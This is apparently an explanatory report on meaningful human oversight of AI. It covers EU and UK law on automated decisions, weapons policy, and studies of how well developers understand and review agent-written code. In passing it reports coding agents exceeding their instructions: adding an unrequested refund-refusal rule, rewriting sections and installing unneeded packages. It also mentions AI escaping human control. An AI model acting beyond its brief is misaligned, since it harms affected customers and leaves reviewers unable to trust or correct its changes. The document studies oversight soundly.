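Suppose an evaluator gives the coding agent 5 for operational control. Mara gets 3 for involvement, 1 for understanding the change, 5 for being able to reject it and 4 for understanding her responsibility. The running score goes from 5 to 3 to 1 and stays there. The experts advised against looking only at the final score, because the separate scores show what to fix. Here, Mara needs to understand the change better, and giving her more power to reject it would not help. The experts also opposed setting a pass mark, since the ratings are subjective.

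*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports an experiment with 72 participants, nearly all under 35. Each participant worked with two simulated firefighting agents, one of which made more of the moral decisions itself. These decisions included whether to put out a fire before evacuating a victim and whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building. Meaningful human control and trust in the agent's morality were higher with the less autonomous agent.

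Explanations also made a difference. Some participants saw which features of the situation had led the agent to keep a decision or pass it on, others saw the decision's possible consequences, and a third group got no additional information. Those who saw the consequences disagreed with the agent more often and took more decisions back, especially in morally sensitive situations. This is more encouraging than the triage study, in which people hardly read the explanations, and it suggests that the content of an explanation matters. Mara would be much more likely to stop if she read in a summary that customers who paid partly with a gift card would no longer get refunds than if she read a list of the files the agent had changed.

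### What the measures miss at a desk

Some of these methods would work in an office with few changes. A researcher could interrupt reviewers to ask what a change does, as others have done with comprehension tests for programmers, or plant faults and measure what share the reviewers catch. But the simulator had a motorcyclist in a known place, so the researchers knew exactly when a driver should intervene. Nobody at the shop knew that Mara had missed anything until a month later, and if the refused customers had given up without complaining, her mistake might never have been counted as a miss.

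Office work also leaves less evidence of how people decide than driving does. A steering wheel can continuously record how hard someone pushes it, while the record of an approval may contain only a name and a time.

The triage study shows that asking reviewers whether they feel in control, though simpler, can mislead in both directions. The health professionals felt in control while following advice from people who knew less than they did, but felt no control when their own answers helped decide who got an intensive care bed. Tomas's answer might also mislead, because he never sees most of the changes his tests block.

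The experiments also concentrate on one person over a short period. A two-minute drive is too short to reveal slow changes, such as a year-long drift towards refusing refunds, and the experiments measure the driver but not the people who designed and authorised the car. Liu and Xu drew on Boardman and Butcher's distinction between meaningful human control, which gives strategic, ethical and legal direction, and "effective human control" over day-to-day operation. Hit rates and reaction times mostly measure effective control. They could show that Mara catches faulty code, but not whether the manager should have asked for stricter refund rules.

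An organisation that has to demonstrate control may also improve its records more than its reviews. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how principles become procedures, and procedures become prompts on an operator's screen. The operator remains formally responsible but may lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. The report therefore proposes judging requirements for transparency and traceability by whether they support human judgement or "merely demonstrate control on paper". The shop could make Mara tick a box confirming that she had considered the affected customers. Its records would look better, and she might feel more responsible, but she still would not know about the gift cards. If the shop instead asked her which customers would be refused after the change, it would learn before the code went live that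 she did not know.

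## What do laws require of the human?

Laws on AI and automated decisions mostly require organisations to give someone the knowledge and authority to oversee a system. Far fewer requirements cover whether that person has enough time or ever disagrees with the system. None of the main European or British rules requires anyone to review code just because AI wrote it.

So the company that has AI score its applicants' recorded interviews is a better first test of these laws than Mara's shop, because lawmakers have paid close attention to decisions about jobs.

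### The EU's AI Act

The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the harm their intended use could do. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as machinery. The Austrian regulator RTR explains how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, supplies the tools (Article 14), and the deployer, which uses the system, assigns the people (Article 26).

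The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must also ensure that the overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
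- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring the system to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

This list covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions well. The first three items concern epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Only the item on automation bias touches on either of the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, so an exhausted overseer, or one whose bonus depends on speed, could still formally have all five abilities.

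Article 14 uses the word "enabled", which puts it closer to the loose reading of the tracing condition than to the strict one. If the hiring manager has a clear manual, an explanation of each score and a button that rejects the AI's list, the provider has probably complied, even if the manager never opens the manual. The provider might also put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but a manager can know about the bias and still give in to it. The company in the example would have an earlier problem, because nobody had explained the scores to it.

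Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If they record their answers before comparing them, the deployer can count how often they disagree, which is some evidence that they are really checking the match. The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those settings could lead to an arrest.

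The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The hiring company would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system and suspend its use if it had reason to think the system endangered health, safety or fundamental rights. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system on them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

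An inspector could check much of this from the provider's instructions, the manager's training record, a job description that gives the manager the final say, and six months of logs. The company could have all of these documents even if the manager approves every list within seconds, because Article 26 does not require the company to record what the manager read or why the manager agreed.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the older safety laws in Annex I.

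McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complained that nobody explains how companies should carry out or enforce human oversight, or who should do it. The criticism is fair for the rules on staffing but too harsh on Article 14, which lists five fairly concrete abilities. McClune observed that many companies usually give the role to an existing employee. Some senior employees who lost their jobs have also returned as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They may well be competent and trained, but it is less certain that they have any authority.

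### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that uses an exception must still protect the people affected, including by letting them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that these safeguards cannot be token gestures, citing European guidance that the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability" to change the decision.

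The AI Act requires somebody to oversee a high-risk system, whereas Article 22 restricts the decisions an organisation may make with no human involved.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and shut them permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*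 (2026). Uber has stopped the violations but appealed the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final decision.

The Uber case was simple in one respect, because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated. But if another company could avoid Article 22 by paying an employee to click "deactivate" whenever the computer recommends it, the article would protect almost nobody.

In 2019, the ICO said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Data Protection Report (2019) said that an organisation's monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The law may treat their decisions as solely automated. This guidance comes closer than Articles 14 and 26 to requiring proof that the reviewer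 did some work.

Employers in particular can expect closer inspection. European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* described the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

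British law now uses a phrase similar to "meaningful human control". Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The separate data protection rules for law enforcement use the same definition.

The definition does not require anyone to involve a person. The hiring company may usually let AI reject applicants by itself, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. If it does so, it must give applicants information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The ICO explains that these provisions cover only significant decisions that a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, so they do not apply if a manager is meaningfully involved.

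Companies therefore have a reason to describe their reviewers as more involved than they are. If the manager approves the AI's rejections without checking them and the company tells applicants that a person decided, the applicants may never find out that the law entitled them to a proper review.

The regulator's test should exclude such a manager. The ICO considers whether a human can really influence a decision before the organisation applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A manager who reverses a rejection after reading the applicant's complaint is intervening, as the safeguards require, but was not involved in the original decision because the review came after it was applied. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and intends to use it in a statutory code of practice. A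 new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Many employers seem not to meet the test. The law firm A&O Shearman reported that the ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about automated decisions in recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. A 2026 ICO impact assessment also cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

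### The parliamentary committee's objection

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants the British rules to be stricter. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), it concluded that gaps in existing law can leave people harmed by AI without redress. It also found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough for meaningful human involvement.

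*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee instead wanted a person who reviews an automated outcome to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one that the system's output has simply shaped.

That standard is hard to meet in draft-and-approve work, because people usually see the AI's answer before forming their own and may defer to it, as many health professionals did in the Dutch triage experiment. To be independent in the committee's sense, the hiring manager might have to assess at least some applicants before seeing their scores. This would take up some of the time the company bought the AI to save.

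Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, added that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their judgement within the time available. Otherwise, an independent reviewer might see what was wrong and be unable to do anything about it. Crick also counted the rejected applicant among the humans who matter, and said the applicant needs to know that AI was involved and where to challenge the result.

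The committee also objected to where the law places responsibility. British laws that could cover AI mostly apply once somebody deploys it, so the burden falls on its users. In the committee's view, large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to customers who have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, with a small company in the operator's place. The hiring company, for example, may have no way to find out how its provider's AI turns a tone of voice into a score for conscientiousness.

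The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended a new AI Bill that would require due diligence from everyone in the supply chain and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions and a single independent regulator. The Bill would prohibit very powerful systems that could do grave damage on a large scale, for instance by escaping human control (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). These recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond and made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

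### Weapons

The American standard for autonomous weapons is a military policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The US government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level depends on the weapon and how forces use it. It has also said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon.

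The directive is more precise about design. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. This requirement is close to the tracking condition. It would not let a weapon behave like Hepworth and colleagues' driverless vehicle, which exceeded the commander's limit when its message failed to get through. The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand, with clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. But the directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a treaty or a new law.

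Progress at the United Nations has been slower. In 2019, governments added an eleventh guiding principle to the ten from 2018, on human-machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. In 2023, the expert group agreed that, where necessary, states should limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. The group's more recent negotiating drafts use the phrase that Wood noted, "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

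Neither the American phrase nor the UN phrase specifies how much human judgment is required. The UN phrase also includes "control". The limits agreed in 2023 resemble the advance restrictions that Wood proposed for weapons nobody can reach after launch.

The expert group's task was to draw up elements of an agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. Its mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. By the start of 2026, the group had produced a draft but no treaty. Because the members decide by consensus, a single government can block a binding rule that nearly all the others want.

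### What the rules leave out

The rules vary most in how they treat tracking.

| Rule | Tracking | Understanding | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Indirect. Deployers must use relevant input data where they control it, and suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. | Providers must make it possible. Deployers must assign competent, trained people. | Explicit. Overseers can disregard, override, reverse or stop. |
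| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirect. People affected can put their case and contest the decision. | Not in the article. Regulators expect reviewers to weigh up the output. | A person able to change the decision must be available under the exceptions. |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Indirect. People affected can make representations. | The regulator's test includes competence. | The test requires real influence before the decision applies. Otherwise people can ask for intervention. |
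| US Directive 3000.09 | Fairly direct. The weapon must keep to the intended time and area or stop. | Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. | There must be clear ways to switch functions off, but nobody has to approve each attack. |
| UN expert group's 2023 report and later drafts | Limits on targets, time, area and scale, where necessary. | Training for operators. | Depends on the context. |

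The European and British rules do not require an organisation to test whether its system would respond if the relevant reasons changed. The hiring company could do this fairly easily by changing one fact, such as a qualification in an application, and checking whether the score changes as it should. Other parts of the AI Act require accuracy and suitable training data, which help a system's output reflect the facts. But a system can predict past performance reviews accurately and still take no account of a reason the company cares about, such as giving a chance to people from unusual backgrounds.

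None of the rules sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum workload. Suppose the hiring manager has to approve 200 of the AI's recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, which may be less than the length of the recorded interview. The manager could still be competent, trained and authorised to reject anyone. A court might well find that such a manager lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, or that nobody working at that speed can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which a company could cite to defend its staffing.

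A fixed minimum review time would be crude, since some cases need far more time than others. It would be more useful to make organisations record how many cases each reviewer handles, how long each review takes and how difficult the cases are. An inspector could then see when the workload had made careful review impossible.

Proof of disagreement is harder to specify. Suppose the AI wrongly rejects 20 out of every 1,000 applicants it assesses. A perfect manager would overrule it 20 times and agree with it 98 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a manager who never looked and always agreed. If the company required managers to overrule the AI in at least 5 per cent of cases, they would have to do so at least 50 times, and at least 30 of those decisions would be wrong.

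This is why the ICO's 2019 advice was right to combine routine agreement with a failure to show genuine assessment. A company could provide better evidence by including some recommendations it knows are wrong and measuring how many the manager catches. None of the rules in the table requires such a test, or requires a company to protect the manager's pay or prospects when rejecting a recommendation slows down hiring. A manager who expects to suffer for rejecting a recommendation has only formal power to overrule the AI.

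### Ordinary software

Mara's review falls outside most of these rules. The AI Act regulates systems by their intended use, so a coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes programs. A program it writes is high-risk only if that program is itself an AI system with one of the listed uses, such as hiring. The provider would then have to meet Article 14 whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The shop's refund program follows fixed rules, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act, and refunds are not a listed use. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore require nothing of Mara even if they already applied.

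Data protection law may apply when the new code refuses a refund, because the code is making a decision about a customer. Mara's approval is unlikely to count as human involvement in that decision, because she approved a general rule beforehand and never considered the customer's case. Even if she had spent a week studying the code, the refusals would still have been automated.

The customer would then have to show that the refusal had a legal or similarly significant effect. This is uncertain for one small refund, though a customer could argue that refusing money the shop legally owes has a legal effect. The case would be stronger if the code also closed the customer's account on suspicion of fraud, as Uber's system did to its drivers. A British customer who succeeded could contest the refusal and ask for a person to look at it. That might get the money back, but it would not oblige the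 shop to review its next change more carefully.

The shop cannot avoid these duties by blaming the agent. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reported that the British regulator, the ICO, had warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously. On 8 October 2026, the ICO began collecting evidence on how businesses control AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quoted the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton noted that an agent that looks up a customer and updates the record is already handling personal data, and that the business using the agent is mostly responsible for this.

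This responsibility belongs to the shop as an organisation. Data protection law does not require the shop to give Mara more than two minutes to review a pull request, or check that she understood it. If the shop's own rules make her answerable for every change she approves, her protection has to come from employment law or from a better procedure at work.

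## Do people understand the AI-written code they approve?

Laws on human oversight mostly require that a person be able to understand a system, not that they actually understand it. In several experiments published in 2026, people who had AI write their code understood it less well, on average, than people who wrote their own, even when the AI's code was better. It is less clear how much this matters, because a person can control a program without knowing every line of it.

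### A game that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files, let them accept or reject its edits, and summarised its work. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

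The agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the 15 requirements on a hidden checklist. Beginners with the agent did as well as experts, but among the chatbot users, stronger programmers built better games.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they had not expected. They could see only the snippets included in the questions. The agent users scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large difference. But the gap depended on the type of question:

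| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users were not much better than chance at recognising their own code, but the two snippets did the same thing, so a person could control the game without knowing which one it contained. It is more worrying that agent users often did not know what a main part of their program was for. But they predicted the effects of a change as well as the chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggested that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves.

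Agent users who reviewed the edits more carefully also understood more. Six students sometimes skipped reviewing the last edits and sent their next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically. These students averaged 62 per cent on the questions, while the seven who sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78 per cent. The second group already knew more about web programming, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot users' average, so reviewing code may not teach people as much as writing it.

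### Better code, less understanding

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. Everyone used the chatbot this time, so the students who had used the agent earlier had to extend their code without it. They scored slightly higher than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Balepur and colleagues found two opposite effects behind this result. The agent users started with better games, which helped them, but they understood those games less well, which held them back. A statistical model estimated each effect in percentage points of the extension score:

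17.7 (better starting code) − 20.4 (weaker understanding) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

Among students whose first games were equally good, the result reverses and the chatbot users do better, because this comparison removes the agent users' head start but not their weaker understanding. For example, suppose an agent user and a chatbot user each met 12 of the 15 requirements. The chatbot user probably remembers where the code checks for a win and can add the new rule there, while the agent user may have to find that code first.

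The reversal is weaker evidence than the scores on the 12 questions because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not control how well each student's first game turned out. A chatbot user who matched an agent user's game may have been the better programmer. The researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz, but a short quiz cannot fully measure a student's ability.

Most developers have their agent available when they need to change something, so the extension task is most relevant when the agent is unavailable or cannot fix its own mistake.

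The students judged their own understanding fairly well. Those who said they understood their code tended to score higher, whereas in the driving experiment, people's feelings of control were a poor guide to their behaviour. A shop might therefore learn something by asking Mara how well she understood a change, if she could answer honestly without getting into trouble. But most students still preferred the agent, even though they knew they understood less. One student rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

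### Learning while AI writes

Reviewers also need general skills that they can apply to code they have never seen. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire such skills when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding faults.

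The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The scores differed most on finding faults, which is a large part of a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin suggested that people learned this skill by getting stuck. The typical programmer without AI had to resolve three errors, while the typical AI user ran into only one.

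The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so asking questions may not have caused the higher scores. Still, AI can help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had studied with AI did better on a later test, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. Those students were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, but excluding rule-breakers removed only part of the gain.

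Both programming experiments used models that are now old. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so not understanding the code may cause harm less often. But people seem to understand less because they have done less of the work themselves, and a better agent leaves them even less to do. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn less from working with agents than with the chat assistant in their study.

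### Code that the reader did not produce

Mara neither wrote the refund change nor asked for it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that included a situation closer to hers. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with AI, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each of the participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

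Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80 per cent in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. Directing the AI helped them find errors, though less than writing the code themselves did. Mara, too, was reviewing code she had never seen. Participants spent an average of just over four minutes on the unseen code, about twice as long as she spent on her review, and still missed a third of the errors.

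The participants also had an easier task than Mara. Each piece of code was short and came with a precise description, and they knew that it contained errors. The errors were small slips, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. A rule against gift cards would look deliberate, and nothing in the code would show that the manager had never asked for it.

The code was probably not hard to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 591 pull requests by three coding agents and found that over 90 per cent of the programming constructs were basic. Mara could probably have understood the gift card rule if she had read that line, but she would also have needed to know the shop's refund policy to recognise the problem.

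### What professionals do

Professionals have to maintain their code, and some of them check it much more carefully than students building a game for course credit, who have little reason to care how it works. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025.

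Nine of the 13 developers directed agents on tasks within their expertise and reviewed every change. Three had unfamiliar tasks. They told the agent what they wanted and did not necessarily read its code, but they closely watched its decisions and the program's output. Two of them stopped it from installing extra software. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar program. None of the 99 survey respondents considered agents suitable for working fully autonomously. "I am responsible for all code and deliverables," one explained.

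These findings show that careful review was possible, but not that it was typical. Huang and colleagues invited people from AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to take their survey, and only about 6 per cent replied. The 13 developers knew that researchers were watching them. They tended to give the agent only one or two steps at a time, which made it practical to check each change. The researchers expected better agents to reduce the need for line-by-line review, and developers may check less as agents produce more.

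The study also recorded whether developers reviewed the code, but did not test whether they understood it. Experienced developers may well get more out of a review than students do. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) tested the understanding of ten experienced developers, who used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers had to add features to an unfamiliar golf application with about 67,000 lines of code. They then explained what they had done and how their solution worked, and graders compared the explanations with the code.

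One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding. "I didn't really look at any files," the developer said. Four others passed about 105 tests on average and explained their work well, although they spent only 1.5 per cent of their time viewing source code. They watched the agent for about a quarter of the session, tried out the running application and ran tests themselves.

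Ten people are too few to show how common either case is, but the cases show that someone can pass most of the tests without understanding the code, and that someone can explain a solution well after reading very little of it. Not everyone who watches an agent will learn as much as those four did. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared an agent with a more limited assistant in an experiment with 24 developers. With the agent, developers finished 62 per cent faster and shifted towards passive supervision, but their code was not significantly more correct.

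### How much understanding is enough?

Requiring reviewers to understand every line would be too strict. Developers have always relied on strangers' code that they have never read. Horowitz and Scharre similarly argued that commanders have never had full awareness of a battlefield. Neither the tracing condition nor Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access requires a person to recognise which of two equivalent snippets is in the program.

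A looser standard would require the reviewer to know a change's purpose and main risks, and to see that the tests pass. Mara knew the change was meant to reduce fraud and saw that the tests had passed. But the code also did something nobody had asked for, and she could not have learned that from knowing its purpose. Agents do this fairly often. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched said that agents might do more than asked, such as rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages.

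A reasonable standard lies between these two. The reviewer should know how the change will affect people and systems, including any effects nobody requested, and what the tests don't cover. For the refund change, Mara should know which customers the shop will now refuse to refund. She could find out by reading the code, trying a refund on an order paid partly with a gift card, or reading a summary she had good reason to trust.

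The results from the four developers in Qiao and colleagues' study suggest that people can get much of this knowledge without reading many lines of code. But the graders looked mainly for a correct account of how the solution worked, which a developer could have given while missing an extra rule.

How much people need to understand also depends on what is at stake. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable leaving code to AI when the task was less critical, less complex or easy to check. This is sensible, but people have to judge the task before they know what the AI has done, and the refund change probably looked easy to check too. It may be safer to ask who would be harmed by a mistake, how soon anyone would notice and whether the shop could undo it. A button in the wrong colour is obvious at once and easy to fix. The shop took a month to discover the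 wrongful refusals, so someone should read the lines that determine who gets paid, even if nobody reads the rest.

Reviewers need less understanding to reject a change than to fix it. Mara could have rejected the pull request as soon as she suspected something was wrong. To fix it herself, she would have needed the kind of knowledge that the agent users lacked when they had to extend their games. She could have asked the agent to fix it, but she would still have had to judge whether the fix worked.

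Mara can leave this deeper knowledge to Tomas, just as someone who runs a healthcare platform but can't program has to rely on other people or other kinds of checks. But if Tomas has also been skimming because he assumes Mara reads everything, nobody at the shop understands the code well enough to answer for it.

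## Do people keep checking as AI output grows?

People who review a lot of code written by agents tend to approve more of it over time and comment on it less. It is unclear how much of this is carelessness, because the agents were improving over the same months. The clearest evidence of inattention comes from an experiment on permission prompts, which a coding agent uses to ask a person to allow one action, such as running a command. Most participants allowed a plainly dangerous command.

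### More code, the same hours

Suppose Mara has five hours a week, or 300 minutes, for code review. Before the shop used a coding agent, her colleagues sent her 30 changes a week:

300 minutes ÷ 30 changes = 10 minutes each

With the agent, the same colleagues send her 150 changes a week, and nobody has given her more time:

300 minutes ÷ 150 changes = 2 minutes each

On these figures, Mara could work as hard as she used to and still only skim the refund change. To keep spending 10 minutes on each change, she would need 25 hours a week. If she kept to 10 minutes without adding hours, the queue would grow by 120 changes a week, and her colleagues would soon ask about the delay.

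*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) describes this imbalance: AI speeds up the production of code, but checking it still depends on how much people can take in. The evidence is thin because it comes from eight sources found in the summer of 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar writing by practitioners. Later figures suggest that the imbalance can be large. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner said that a week's commits (saved code changes) had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of pull requests because agents produced code faster than people could review it.

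Reading speeds vary, but at 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would once have needed about 45 minutes to read a week of this practitioner's code, if it came to 300 lines. The new amount would take 25 to 50 hours. Even at twice that speed, it would take 12.5 to 25 hours, which leaves little time for anything else. This is one person's account, and some of the lines may have been in files that nobody needs to read. Growth at a whole company is likely to be slower. At Honeycomb, a software company, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month across GitHub in June 2026.

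Each change may also take more work to review than its length suggests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, pointed out that a generated change can arrive without a clear reason, proper testing or anyone to maintain it, leaving the reviewer to supply what is missing. They called this "reviewability debt".

Targets can add to the pressure. If the manager judges Mara by how many changes the shop merges each week, she can improve her figures at once by clicking to approve a change. If she rejects it, she has to write an explanation and review the next version, and her figures don't improve until somebody has fixed the problem. The harm from a bad approval comes later and may never appear in her figures. The shop took a month to discover the wrongful refusals, and by then Mara would already have had credit for the merge. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually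 slowing us down?*, noted that when Uber measured the impact of AI, it concentrated on how much its output had increased. Such a measure need not become a target for individual engineers, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the code.

### What developers say the pressure does

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how agents affect review, based on 3,100 articles and Reddit threads analysed with the help of language models. In the simplest part of the theory, a heavier review load makes people read less closely. One developer wrote that an engineer with 200 generated pull requests to review in a single work cycle is "skimming, not reading". A heavier load also makes people less willing to review well, particularly when they spend the day reviewing instead of coding, which many of them enjoy.

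Generated code can also make a reviewer less careful because it looks tidy and professional. And there may be nobody to ask why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to work out what it is meant to do before judging whether it does it. Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the damage can compound. Someone who skims one change learns less about the program, as one would expect from the comprehension experiments, and so knows less when reviewing the next.

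Under the same theory, none of this is inevitable, because reviewers who distrust AI read more closely and a team can decide which changes most need a person's attention. Agarwal and colleagues offered these links as claims for others to test, since they had collected developers' beliefs but had not measured their behavior.

Developers can find agents helpful and still find supervising them demanding. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload. But 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. A manager who asks only whether agents save time would hear that they do, and might see no reason to give reviewers more time.

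### Four hundred reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether individual reviewers habituate as they gain experience with agents, meaning that they pay less attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests. They used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them. These people had written 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten parts.

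| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
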